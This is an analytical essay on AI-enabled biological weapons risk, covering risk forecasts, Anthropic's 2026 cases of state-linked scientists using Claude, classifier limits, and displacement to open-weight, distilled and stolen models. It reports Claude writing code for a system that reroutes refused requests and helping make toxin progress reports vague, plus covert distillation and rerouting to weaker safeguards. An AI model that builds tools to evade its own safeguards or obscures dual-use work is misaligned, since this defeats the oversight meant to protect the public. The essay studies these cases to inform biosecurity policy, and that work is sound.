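Multiplying Righetti's central figures for each level of education shows how much of the risk from lone actors comes from each level. The totals differ slightly from the published ones, which come from simulations. The last column adds a hypothetical safeguard that removes all of AI's help to people without the doctorate but does not hinder those who have it.

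| Lone actors | Before AI help | With AI help | With AI help and the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 0.12% (74%) | 0.24% (21%) | 0.24% (85%) |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 0.03% (19%) | 0.69% (60%) | 0.03% (11%) |
| Others | 0.01% (6%) | 0.21% (18%) | 0.01% (4%) |
| Total annual risk | 0.16% | 1.14% | 0.28% |

(The figures in brackets are shares of the total and may not add to 100% because of rounding.)

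The safeguard removes three quarters of the risk, and the doctorate holders' share of the risk rises from 21% to 85%. The risk from them stays at 0.24%, twice what it was before AI, though Righetti assumed this doubling rather than measuring it. If AI did not help doctorate holders, the safeguard would bring the total risk back to 0.16%.

This is a shift toward better-qualified attackers, but not toward states. Many of these attackers would have legitimate access to laboratories, so the remaining risk would overlap heavily with insider risk.

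The gap between GovAI's 0.15% and the expert survey's 0.3% does not measure the risk from states and accidents, though Righetti suggests that accidents may explain part of it. GovAI's figure covers epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths and the survey's covers only those with more than 100,000, so the first is not a part of the second. GovAI's range for the 0.15%, from 0.02% to 1.4%, is also much wider than the gap.

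### Whether AI has met the survey's conditions

Most participants in the 2025 survey thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey, and newer models perform much better. Taken literally, the experts' forecast now puts the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 1.5%, unless new safeguards reduce it.

For the laboratory condition, however, the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% depends on AI providing far more help than Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models found, though current models may help more.

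The forecasters questioned by Parry and colleagues had expected AI to help novices in a laboratory much more than it did. Their median predictions were 27% success with AI and 12% without it, against actual rates of 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% with AI and 30% without, and superforecasters were closest, predicting 16% and 8%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By contrast, forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test.

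Their first estimate, 0.3%, came after o3 had matched the virologists, yet it was a fifth of what the earlier experts had predicted for that situation. The two panels had different members, which may explain some of the gap. The later forecasters may also have assumed that companies would keep their safeguards in place, in which case 0.3% already includes the benefit and the safeguards may be preventing a great deal of harm. Or the earlier experts may have overreacted when asked to imagine a dramatic advance in AI, in which case there was less risk to prevent in the first place. The surveys don't show which explanation is right.

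### How much weight the numbers can bear

Events in 2028 will hardly test the forecasts, because even if the risk is 1.5%, a year without an epidemic is 98.5% likely.

The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. If both groups accepted the 2025 experts' proportions, AI would multiply the risk by about 4.2 and the package would bring it down to 1.3 times the original level. The shares would then shift in the same way at both estimates, but the package would prevent at least 14 expected deaths a year at the lower estimate and at least 2,800 at the higher one, counting only 100,000 deaths per epidemic.

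The median answer to some questions may represent few participants' views. Righetti reports that participants in the 2025 survey split into two camps over whether anyone could design a virus capable of causing an epidemic. The disagreement predates the current models. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01%, and the median biorisk expert at 1%.

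The similar results from GovAI and the expert survey are weaker confirmation than they seem. Righetti worked on both and used some of the survey's answers in the model, though without knowing the survey's overall estimate of 0.3%. The eleven reviewers of the GovAI model read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own figures, which may have biased them toward it. Even so, some reviewers' ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

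Automated estimates still depend on judgement. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) used software to estimate the chance that each step in a model's weapon instructions would work, then multiplied the chances together. For anthrax instructions from a small open-weight model, the software gave a 1.2% chance of success, while two human raters with PhD-level knowledge gave 16.5%. To estimate annual casualties, they multiplied the expected casualties per attempt by 30, the number of mass murders in 2017. This gave 568 expected casualties a year for sarin, which assumes that every mass murder was an attempted sarin attack. Kim and Potluri describe the scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they cover only non-state actors.

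The 2025 survey's conditions concerned language models, so none of these estimates covers specialised design tools, which might be how AI helps states most. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in a policy discussion distinguished language models, which make biological knowledge available to more people, from design tools, which may extend what sophisticated actors can do. Design tools could make a state programme more dangerous even if language models gave novices no help.

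## State-linked laboratories found using Claude in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could also help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the scientists had some tie to a government, and all had got round the rules that bar the use of Claude in certain countries. The cases appear to fit the claim that safeguards shut out novices and leave states as the remaining threat, but they are limited evidence for it because Anthropic chose them for being unusual and does not say that any of the scientists meant harm.

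Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, much of it hacking, fraud, propaganda and surveillance. The users doing biology work accessed Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not the stronger Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, partly because identifying the scientists could endanger them.

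### The five cases

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that would affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Many of the scientists were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform hid where its customers were and what they asked. Its developer knew that customers disliked being blocked, and so set up the platform to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

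Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for a new version of the rerouting system, which the developer had presented as a way to avoid needless refusals. The classifiers had blocked every exchange in the original set of requests, but the chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

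In the second case, a researcher with a credible institutional background exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs. The plan was at an early stage, but it included engineering viruses with enhanced pandemic potential, and the group probably had samples to work with. Anthropic mentions no government link in this case, though the researcher was in a country it doesn't serve.

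All of these exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic describes the help as mostly clerical, covering data analysis and study planning. It credits its classifiers with keeping the researcher off the stronger models. That is plausible, but Anthropic does not describe a failed attempt to use a stronger model, and the researcher may have chosen the weaker ones because they are cheaper.

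In the third case, a scientist received much more capable help. A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The application came from a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox and mpox. The project aimed to find a gene that helps the virus suppress immune defences and to confirm that removing it weakens the virus in mice. The classifiers allowed this because the stated goal was a weaker virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's effect.

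Finishing a grant application in an hour saves time but may add little to the danger. Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests that making an easy step easier changes the overall chance of success only slightly. A laboratory with high-containment facilities can presumably write its own applications. Help with the experimental design is closer to the difficult part of the work.

The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher, in a state-supported programme, used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from venomous animals and then software that proposed improved versions of them. The stated aim was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. Some of the molecules in the atlas act on pain, but others cause paralysis and come from export-controlled toxins. Anthropic says international assessments had already raised concerns about work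 on this class of toxins in the same place.

The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to be vague about what this toxin and viral protein were. Anthropic does not separately estimate how much Claude helped either toxin project. Across all the dual-use work Anthropic found, Claude's help ranged from organising documents to real research assistance.

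### What the classifiers stopped

Anthropic's classifiers blocked little of the toxin work, as the company had intended. It had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were trained researchers working on new compounds. A classifier strict enough to stop them would also have stopped much drug research. Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot separate such toxin work from drug research, and that only approved users should get the most advanced help with biology.

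The bird flu and chikungunya researchers were also well-resourced experts, but according to Anthropic, safeguards aimed at novices and other weak actors hindered them because their work involved dangerous contagious viruses.

The safeguards may have removed a larger share of AI's potential help for experts than for novices. Sonnet 4 improved participants' written plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial, so a novice limited to that model would still gain something. A virologist who gets only clerical help from it has lost most of the benefit of AI. But the virologist still has the training, laboratory and virus samples, so the risk that existed before AI remains.

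The classifiers' good record on known dangers also has a gap. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed an 11-month lapse affecting exchanges with its contractors. The contractors were not the customers in the five cases, but however well the filters work on the public service, they did not protect the affected exchanges.

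Anthropic also argues that users who openly state malicious intent tend to be unsophisticated. A more capable user can present each request as medical research, and may sincerely believe that it is, as many of Biopreparat's junior staff did. When classifiers automatically stop the blatant requests, human investigators are left mostly with ambiguous requests from trained people. Their caseload can therefore shift toward professionals even if the mix of people trying to do harm stays the same.

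In February 2026, Anthropic listed only continued testing as its protection against novel weapons. It has since launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology, because it could no longer rule out that current models would help a sophisticated user. These broader safeguards restrict states' scientists as well as novices, so they should shift the remaining risk toward states less than the 2025 classifiers would. They should also hinder legitimate research more.

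### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that the company did not say how many had this potential. If "most" means more than half, the number is at most about 17.

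Some coverage made the result sound worse than it was. In the CNN story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips described all 35 efforts as potentially concerning. Gounder wrote that the scientists in the orthopoxvirus case were trying to make the viruses better at evading immune defences, but the application proposed to weaken the viruses.

The sweep is better evidence of what state-linked scientists normally do with Claude than the five cases are, because Anthropic did not pick its projects individually for being alarming. But the sweep began with state institutions, so everything it found was bound to have a state link. Estimating states' share of dangerous use would require a similar search among other users.

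### Why the sample looks like states

The five cases are public only because investigators noticed the accounts and Anthropic then considered the cases worth publishing. The company says the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people use a model in worrying ways, and 50 of them (5%) work for states. If each state user has a 10% chance of ending up in a published case and each of the others has a 0.1% chance, the company can expect to publish five state cases and about one other. States would account for about 84% of the published cases, and there would be a 39% chance that none of the other 950 people appeared in one.

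The figures of 10% and 0.1% are arbitrary, but there are reasons to expect a large difference. A novice in a permitted country who asks a blatant question gets a refusal and may never interest an investigator. Every scientist in the five cases had broken the regional rules, and Anthropic gives that as its reason for the bans in both toxin cases. A user with the same project in a permitted country would not have given Anthropic this reason for a ban.

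Public reporting by cybersecurity firms has long had a similar problem. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examined 700 public reports of targeted hacking, 629 from companies that sell protection and 71 from independent research centres. The companies seldom wrote about attacks on activists and charities, which cannot pay for expensive security. They favoured new techniques and prominent victims, which attract customers. Anthropic's business is different, but a case involving a military institute is also more newsworthy than one involving a lone user who made no progress.

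Counting more cases over time would not solve this. If Anthropic published ten biology cases next year, the increase could reflect more misuse or more investigators. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents, warns that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) adds that organisations seldom report the controls that worked.

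### What evasion reveals about intent

Anyone who uses Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it has to get round the block, whether they are developing a vaccine or a weapon. All five groups hid something, which makes them look guilty, but getting round the block does not by itself show that a group was developing a weapon.

Using a chatbot in a country where its developer does not offer it is also common. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, studied scientists' use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in countries including China, Russia and Iran. They trained a program to recognise the early ChatGPT's style, such as its fondness for the word “delve”, and applied it to papers posted online before peer review. By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of the papers, and use was 7.7% higher in the countries without access.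 More than 80% of the papers from those countries came from China, and the gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public.

The study measured help with writing, which it inferred from style, mostly in fields far from research on dangerous viruses. It still shows that many scientists who do no weapons work will get around a regional block when the tool is useful.

Concealment that isn't needed to get past a regional block, such as telling Claude to keep a toxin's identity vague in a progress report, may reveal more. But scientists also keep secrets from rivals, and weapons work is presumably rare among such projects. If one project in 100 served a weapons programme, and those projects were five times as likely as the others to hide their subject, finding that a project hid its subject would raise the chance that it was weapons work from 1% to about 5%. That may justify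 an investigation, but it is far from proof.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the scientists' publications, their institutions' affiliations, their funding and other evidence about the country. He considers secrecy a possible sign of weapons work, but also a natural result of scientists wanting the best tools. An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European colleagues already have.

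Government support is weak evidence too, because governments pay for much of the world's virology. Koblentz notes that the US military conducts and sponsors research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops. Many American laboratories would also count as state-linked if government support were enough.

Two outsiders who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release were more alarmed. In the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quoted Andrew Weber, a former assistant US secretary of defence, who called the cases “chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers” using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

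Weber's description goes beyond what Anthropic found. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. Biopreparat's research also looked civilian from outside, which is a reason not to dismiss Weber's reading. But a real medical project and a hidden weapons programme could both look innocent, so the conversations cannot show which one Anthropic found.

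### Whether the safeguards moved anyone

In the chikungunya case, the platform sent requests to another company's model when Claude refused, so the fraction of blocked requests displaced elsewhere (d in the first section's formula) was above zero for these users. The relative harm of the new route, k, is unknown because, as Gounder noted, Anthropic did not say which model received the requests or whether it answered them.

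These users were working scientists both before and after Claude refused them. The safeguard could have raised the danger from states by displacement only if it had pushed people who were not already working for a state into a state programme. None of the five cases describes a blocked novice joining a laboratory or a group finding a government sponsor. The case does support the concern that refusals send people to less guarded models. The same Anthropic report adds to that concern with its account of Chinese AI companies copying Claude's abilities.

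Better models would be a simpler explanation for why state-linked laboratories were found using Claude in 2026. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. By the summer of 2026, Opus 5 could draft a detailed research proposal in an hour. Scientists everywhere, including at military institutes, had more reason to use such models, and that would have been true even if no company had built a classifier. Any resulting rise in the risk from states would come from the better models rather than from safeguards.

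There is also no earlier period to compare with. Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. To detect a shift, Anthropic would need to repeat the same search at regular intervals, include users in permitted countries, and report how many blocked requests came from apparent beginners. It could also compare results from before and after a change in the safeguards.

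Many security specialists still worry about less skilled actors. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, polled over 100 national security specialists, as reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Seventy per cent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states. That wording includes weaker states, which might gain more from AI than a government with an experienced programme, though none of the five cases identifies a weaker state.

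### Whether to believe Anthropic, and what to do

Some critics doubted the whole account. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted an unnamed X user who complained that Anthropic's claims “cannot be verified” and that the media had repeated them without asking meaningful questions. Other critics have accused AI companies of spreading panic to show how powerful their models are.

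The complaint about verification is largely fair. Outsiders cannot examine the conversations, and without names or countries they cannot look up the laboratories. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with governments and other AI companies, but that does not help the public check them. Anthropic also has an interest in the story. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, noted that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had resigned two days earlier with a warning about the dangers of AI.

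However, Anthropic admitted that a banned operator returned within days, that Claude helped build a system for avoiding Claude's refusals, and that one of the company's best models drafted the orthopoxvirus application. A company inventing a success story would probably have left these details out. They make the individual cases more believable, but they do not correct for how Anthropic selected the cases.

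David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, praised the disclosure. In the organisation's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he wrote that the debate was no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI, and that people should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them. His first point fits the report's hacking and fraud cases well but is too strong for the biology cases, because Anthropic does not assert that these scientists intended misuse.

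Some critics objected to leaving such decisions to companies. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies were in an uncomfortable position, making value judgements for society without democratic oversight. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases, but called it bad news that its efforts were voluntary. He wants the government to review the most powerful models for national security risks. US Representative Greg Casar called on Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI, such as creating biological weapons, Common Dreams reported.

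Weber wants companies to limit these models to trusted researchers because he believes that Russia, China and North Korea are developing prohibited weapons. That limit might have kept the orthopoxvirus laboratory from using Opus 5. It would have hindered the chikungunya scientists less, because they already had a second model.

Jason Kaelber, a researcher who works on AI and on how viruses jump between species, doubts that stronger safeguards on the leading models would prevent biological threats. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), he argues that existing tools let moderately skilled people change the properties of known viruses, but cannot invent a virus from nothing or replace the biological supply chain. He draws a comparison with designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. In 2022 a team had to test about 1,000 designs on average to find one that worked, and by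 2025 only about two, so a small team can now do work that once needed a large one.

If Kaelber is right, the boundary between well-resourced and other actors is moving, and chatbot safeguards do little to stop it. He would base defence on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. A vaccine or treatment works regardless of who released the virus. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, which predates the five cases, recommended physical controls such as DNA synthesis screening. These may hold up better than refusals. But the bird flu group probably had virus samples already, and a state can run its own suppliers, so controls on materials also work better against weak actors than against established laboratories.

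### What a company can see and a government cannot

The cases show that an AI company can learn about research that outsiders would otherwise struggle to see, even if they reveal little about states' share of the threat. Grant applications describe planned experiments, and progress reports describe a programme's aims and how far it has got. Anthropic says that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets in this way, and that companies like it will increasingly see things that governments and international bodies cannot.

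Western governments learned much about Biopreparat from defectors, years after it began. A government that knew which institutes were asking Claude about which viruses might notice a suspicious programme earlier, and could use diplomacy or sanctions while the work was still being planned. It could also combine the conversations with the evidence Koblentz wants, including intelligence that no AI company has. This would help mainly against organised programmes, which refusals hinder least.

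Banning an account can cut off this source of information. After Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts, it learned more when the operator returned, including that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. If the operator had instead moved entirely to a model running on its own computers, Anthropic would have seen none of this. But leaving such an account open would mean continuing to help with research that might be dangerous, so a company has to weigh that help against what it and the authorities might learn.

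This kind of monitoring will also cover many innocent people. Most of the 35 efforts were ordinary civilian science, and a scientist whose conversations reach a foreign intelligence service could get into trouble at home without having done anything wrong. Now that Anthropic has described what it can see, the programmes with the most to hide have good reason to stop using Claude, while ordinary scientists have less reason to leave. Monitoring the remaining users may therefore reveal less about what weapons programmes are doing.

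## Where blocked users can go: open-weight, copied and stolen models

Novices whom Claude refuses can ask another company's model, download a model and run it without filters, or give up on biology and buy a gun. If most of them find another model that is just as useful, safeguards change neither the amount of risk nor states' share of it. Nobody has measured how many blocked users switch, so the best evidence on displacement comes from older security measures, especially airport metal detectors.

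### Metal detectors and kidnappings

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports elsewhere followed. Until then, hijackers had seized more than 16 aircraft a quarter worldwide. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) estimates the effects of six policies, including this screening, from quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks between 1968 and 1988. It uses a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts the number of each type of attack from the numbers of all types in earlier quarters. Added variables switch on when a policy begins, to measure how far each policy moved the counts away from the earlier pattern.

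They estimated that the detectors led to about 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but also to almost 12 more hostage-takings away from aircraft and 7 more assassinations. Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups, like businesses, economise on scarce resources, so when one type of attack starts to require more of them, the groups switch to similar types. Kidnappers could hope for the same ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity as hijackers.

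On these figures, about 1.4 other attacks replaced each hijacking. This is possible because the people and money needed for one hijacking may be enough for several smaller attacks. If all the attacks were equally harmful, dk in the displacement formula from the first section would be about 1.4, and the detectors would have done more harm than good. The actual result was worse, because kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, as Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) note in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*.

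Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, later estimated that the detectors added 7.79 fatal attacks per quarter. A second method put the increase at 14, assuming the detectors caused all of it. However, a simpler model that left out the detectors and every other policy fitted the data better by one standard measure. Comparing attacks before and after 1973 also cannot fully separate the effect of the detectors from the effects of other changes around that time.

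Later work suggests displacement was large but perhaps not complete. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, describes a 2006 review of five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by 6.25 per period and other attacks rose by 6.8, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so their results are not fully independent.

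Hsu and Apel (2015) object in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* that displacement is “far from inevitable”. Research on ordinary crime often finds the opposite effect, where a measure also reduces crimes it was not aimed at. Hsu and Apel studied groups that had attacked aviation before airports introduced metal detectors. They found some displacement and some reduction in other attacks, varying with the method, target and weapon.

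Hijackers also found ways past the detectors. Between 1978 and 1981, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, some carried plastic guns, and others threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid they said was flammable.

### What carries over to AI

Displacement should be easier now than it was in 1973, partly because one chatbot is a closer substitute for another than a kidnapping is for a hijacking. Someone who switches models can keep the same plan and lose only a little time. Being blocked also tends to carry less risk: a hijacker caught by a detector faces arrest, whereas a chatbot user is often only refused and can ask another model the same question a minute later.

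But the groups that hijacked aircraft already had the people and weapons to kidnap someone. A novice turns to AI because they lack expertise, so a second model helps them only if it is both good at biology and willing to answer. Some people will give up after a refusal, particularly if they were never very committed.

The metal detector study would also be almost impossible to repeat for biological attacks. A fall of 14 hijackings a quarter is easy to detect when there were 16 before. The Global Terrorism Database lists only 36 biological attacks since 1970, fewer than one a year, so even if a safeguard halved that rate, it could take decades to be confident that the rate had fallen. Open-weight, copied and stolen models are easier to study than the people who might use them.

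### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are available to every kind of attacker, and they are catching up with closed ones. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were six months to a year behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) put the average gap at about four months on Epoch's general index. Mozilla's own analysis, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, put it at 4.4 months.

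*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. An attacker can choose the better model, so the shorter lag matters more.

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's Barry found a longer gap for hacking, and a general score does not measure the gap in biology. Evidence from 2025 suggests that the gap in biology was short. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge related to biological risk. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models of either kind came within five points of the estimated score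 for human experts.

Active Site's laboratory trial and the later one with Beam and Kimi K3 suggested that a high score on such a test does not mean a novice can put the model to use. At least in 2025, open-weight models nearly matched closed ones in biology, but there was no clear evidence that either kind could take a beginner through the laboratory work.

Developers can make an open-weight model safer before they release it, but Zhang points out that users can later train away its refusals and switch off any filters around it. Removing dangerous knowledge is harder to undo, because the user has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

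Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is also useful in medicine, so a developer that removes too much of it from a model makes the model worse for legitimate scientists. Even after the removal, a model that reasons well could use scientific papers that the user gives it.

Few novices have the computers to run the largest models or the skill to retrain them, but they may need neither, because hosting companies rent out access to open-weight models and a skilled user can post a modified copy for others. Organised groups and states can retrain a model in private, where no company can monitor how they use it.

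A developer that discovers misuse can tighten the filters on a closed model, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies regard restricting the release of downloadable models as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for doing so. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

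### Models copied from Claude

A developer can catch up through distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions and training its own model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it covertly with Claude, and says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February 2026. These are the five largest campaigns for which it gives totals:

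| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

(The daily averages assume that the first two campaigns lasted for all three months.)

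Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, but outsiders cannot examine the account records, and Anthropic competes with all these companies.

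Most of the copying concerned programming, reasoning and long tasks rather than biology, but this may make little difference to the biological risk. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little biology, because the model learns to reason better in general. A filter that blocks Claude's answers about viruses would therefore not stop a competitor from using Claude's other answers to build a model that is better at virology.

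Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from it. Anthropic's classifiers are not part of those models, which will refuse dangerous requests only if their own developers train them to. Anthropic does not estimate how much of the models' ability in biology came from Claude, so it is unclear how much further behind they would be without distillation.

A lone actor cannot run thousands of false accounts and train a large model, but a company or government can. If a company then publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot does with its Kimi models, distillation may help everyone, including novices and people whom Claude would have refused.

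Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. It gave up on Fable after the model's safeguards interfered. Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

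Fable's safeguards may have lowered the quality of Zhipu's model somewhat, which would help explain why the gap in hacking is longer than the general one. But GLM-5.3 still became the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, according to Barry. The safeguards could have done much more if other companies had been equally strict.

A user who leaves Claude for a more permissive service may still receive Claude's answers. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did something similar. Some people who thought they were using a Chinese model were therefore subject to Anthropic's classifiers, at least for the questions the companies forwarded.

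### Stolen models and models that states build

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the current model without the classifiers. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a capable organisation can train it away. Stealing a model from a well-defended company and then running it requires skilled hackers and a lot of computing power. Hardly anyone except a few states and the strongest criminal groups could do both. Anthropic did not claim that its 2025 security standard would stop a state programme that specifically targeted the company.

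Theft would add to the danger from states in absolute terms if the stolen model were much better than anything they could get legally. Open-weight models are about three or four months behind closed ones, so a thief gains little more than that time, and a weapons programme that expects to last for years could wait. Theft becomes more attractive if the gap in biology is longer than the gap in general capability, if developers stop releasing their strongest models openly, or if the target is a model its owner keeps for internal use.

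Safeguards could give a state another reason to steal a model, since its scientists cannot get the same help through an ordinary account. This would displace only people who already worked for the state, and the safeguard would have denied them help until the state stole a model.

A government can also train its own model, or start with an open-weight one and add its own data, which is much cheaper. A state with an old weapons programme may have laboratory results that no public model was trained on, so a model trained on them could be unusually useful to it even if the model's general ability is mediocre.

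Anthropic's account of the forwarded requests suggests that not every state has a private supply of AI, at least for routine work. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, used what appeared to be Kimi to study surveillance footage of one person, and the request was forwarded to Claude. DeepSeek also forwarded requests from someone working with data from an agency tied to Russia's Ministry of Defence, which exposed working passwords for a government database.

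Neither case involved biology, and a secret weapons programme would presumably be more careful. But in both, people did government work with ordinary commercial services without knowing which company received their data. Some state laboratories could depend on commercial models as much as a university does, and safeguards would hinder them to a similar degree.

### How long novices stay blocked

How much open-weight models limit the claimed shift toward states and well-resourced organisations depends on how long they lag behind safeguarded models and how quickly danger grows as models improve. If open-weight models are good enough, novices switch to them and safeguards do little to shift the threat. But if they lag, safeguards keep the best help from novices for a while, and states can use that time to build, copy or steal what they need.

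Suppose that the risk AI adds through novices grows at a steady rate and doubles every T months. If every blocked novice switches to an open-weight model that is L months behind, the safeguard removes this fraction of the added risk:

1 − 2^(−L/T).

Mozilla's figures provide one way to fill in the formula. The length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and open-weight models are 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the added risk grew in proportion to task length, the safeguard would remove about 43% of it. If the risk doubled only once a year, the same lag would remove about 22%, because the risk would grow less in those 4.4 months.

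In the invented example from the first section, a safeguard removes 0.3 percentage points of novice risk, and the state share rises from 20% to 29%. If every blocked novice switches to a model 4.4 months behind, and we assume the faster rate of growth, the safeguard removes only about 0.13 points. The state share then rises to 23%, a shift about a third as large.

Models may give novices almost no practical help until they reach a certain level, and then give them a lot. In that case, the safeguard removes the full 0.3 points for 4.4 months after the first closed model reaches that level, and nothing once an open-weight model catches up. The state share rises to 29% during those months, then drops back to 20%. Over the whole period, the safeguard lowers the chance of an event by 0.11 percentage points. A government that moved its defences toward states after seeing the higher share would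 probably do so just as the threat from novices returned.

Both calculations overstate the displacement because they assume that all blocked novices switch. Some will not know which model to choose, some will be refused again, and some will lose interest. Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If that continued, open-weight models' lag would shrink, and so would the benefit.

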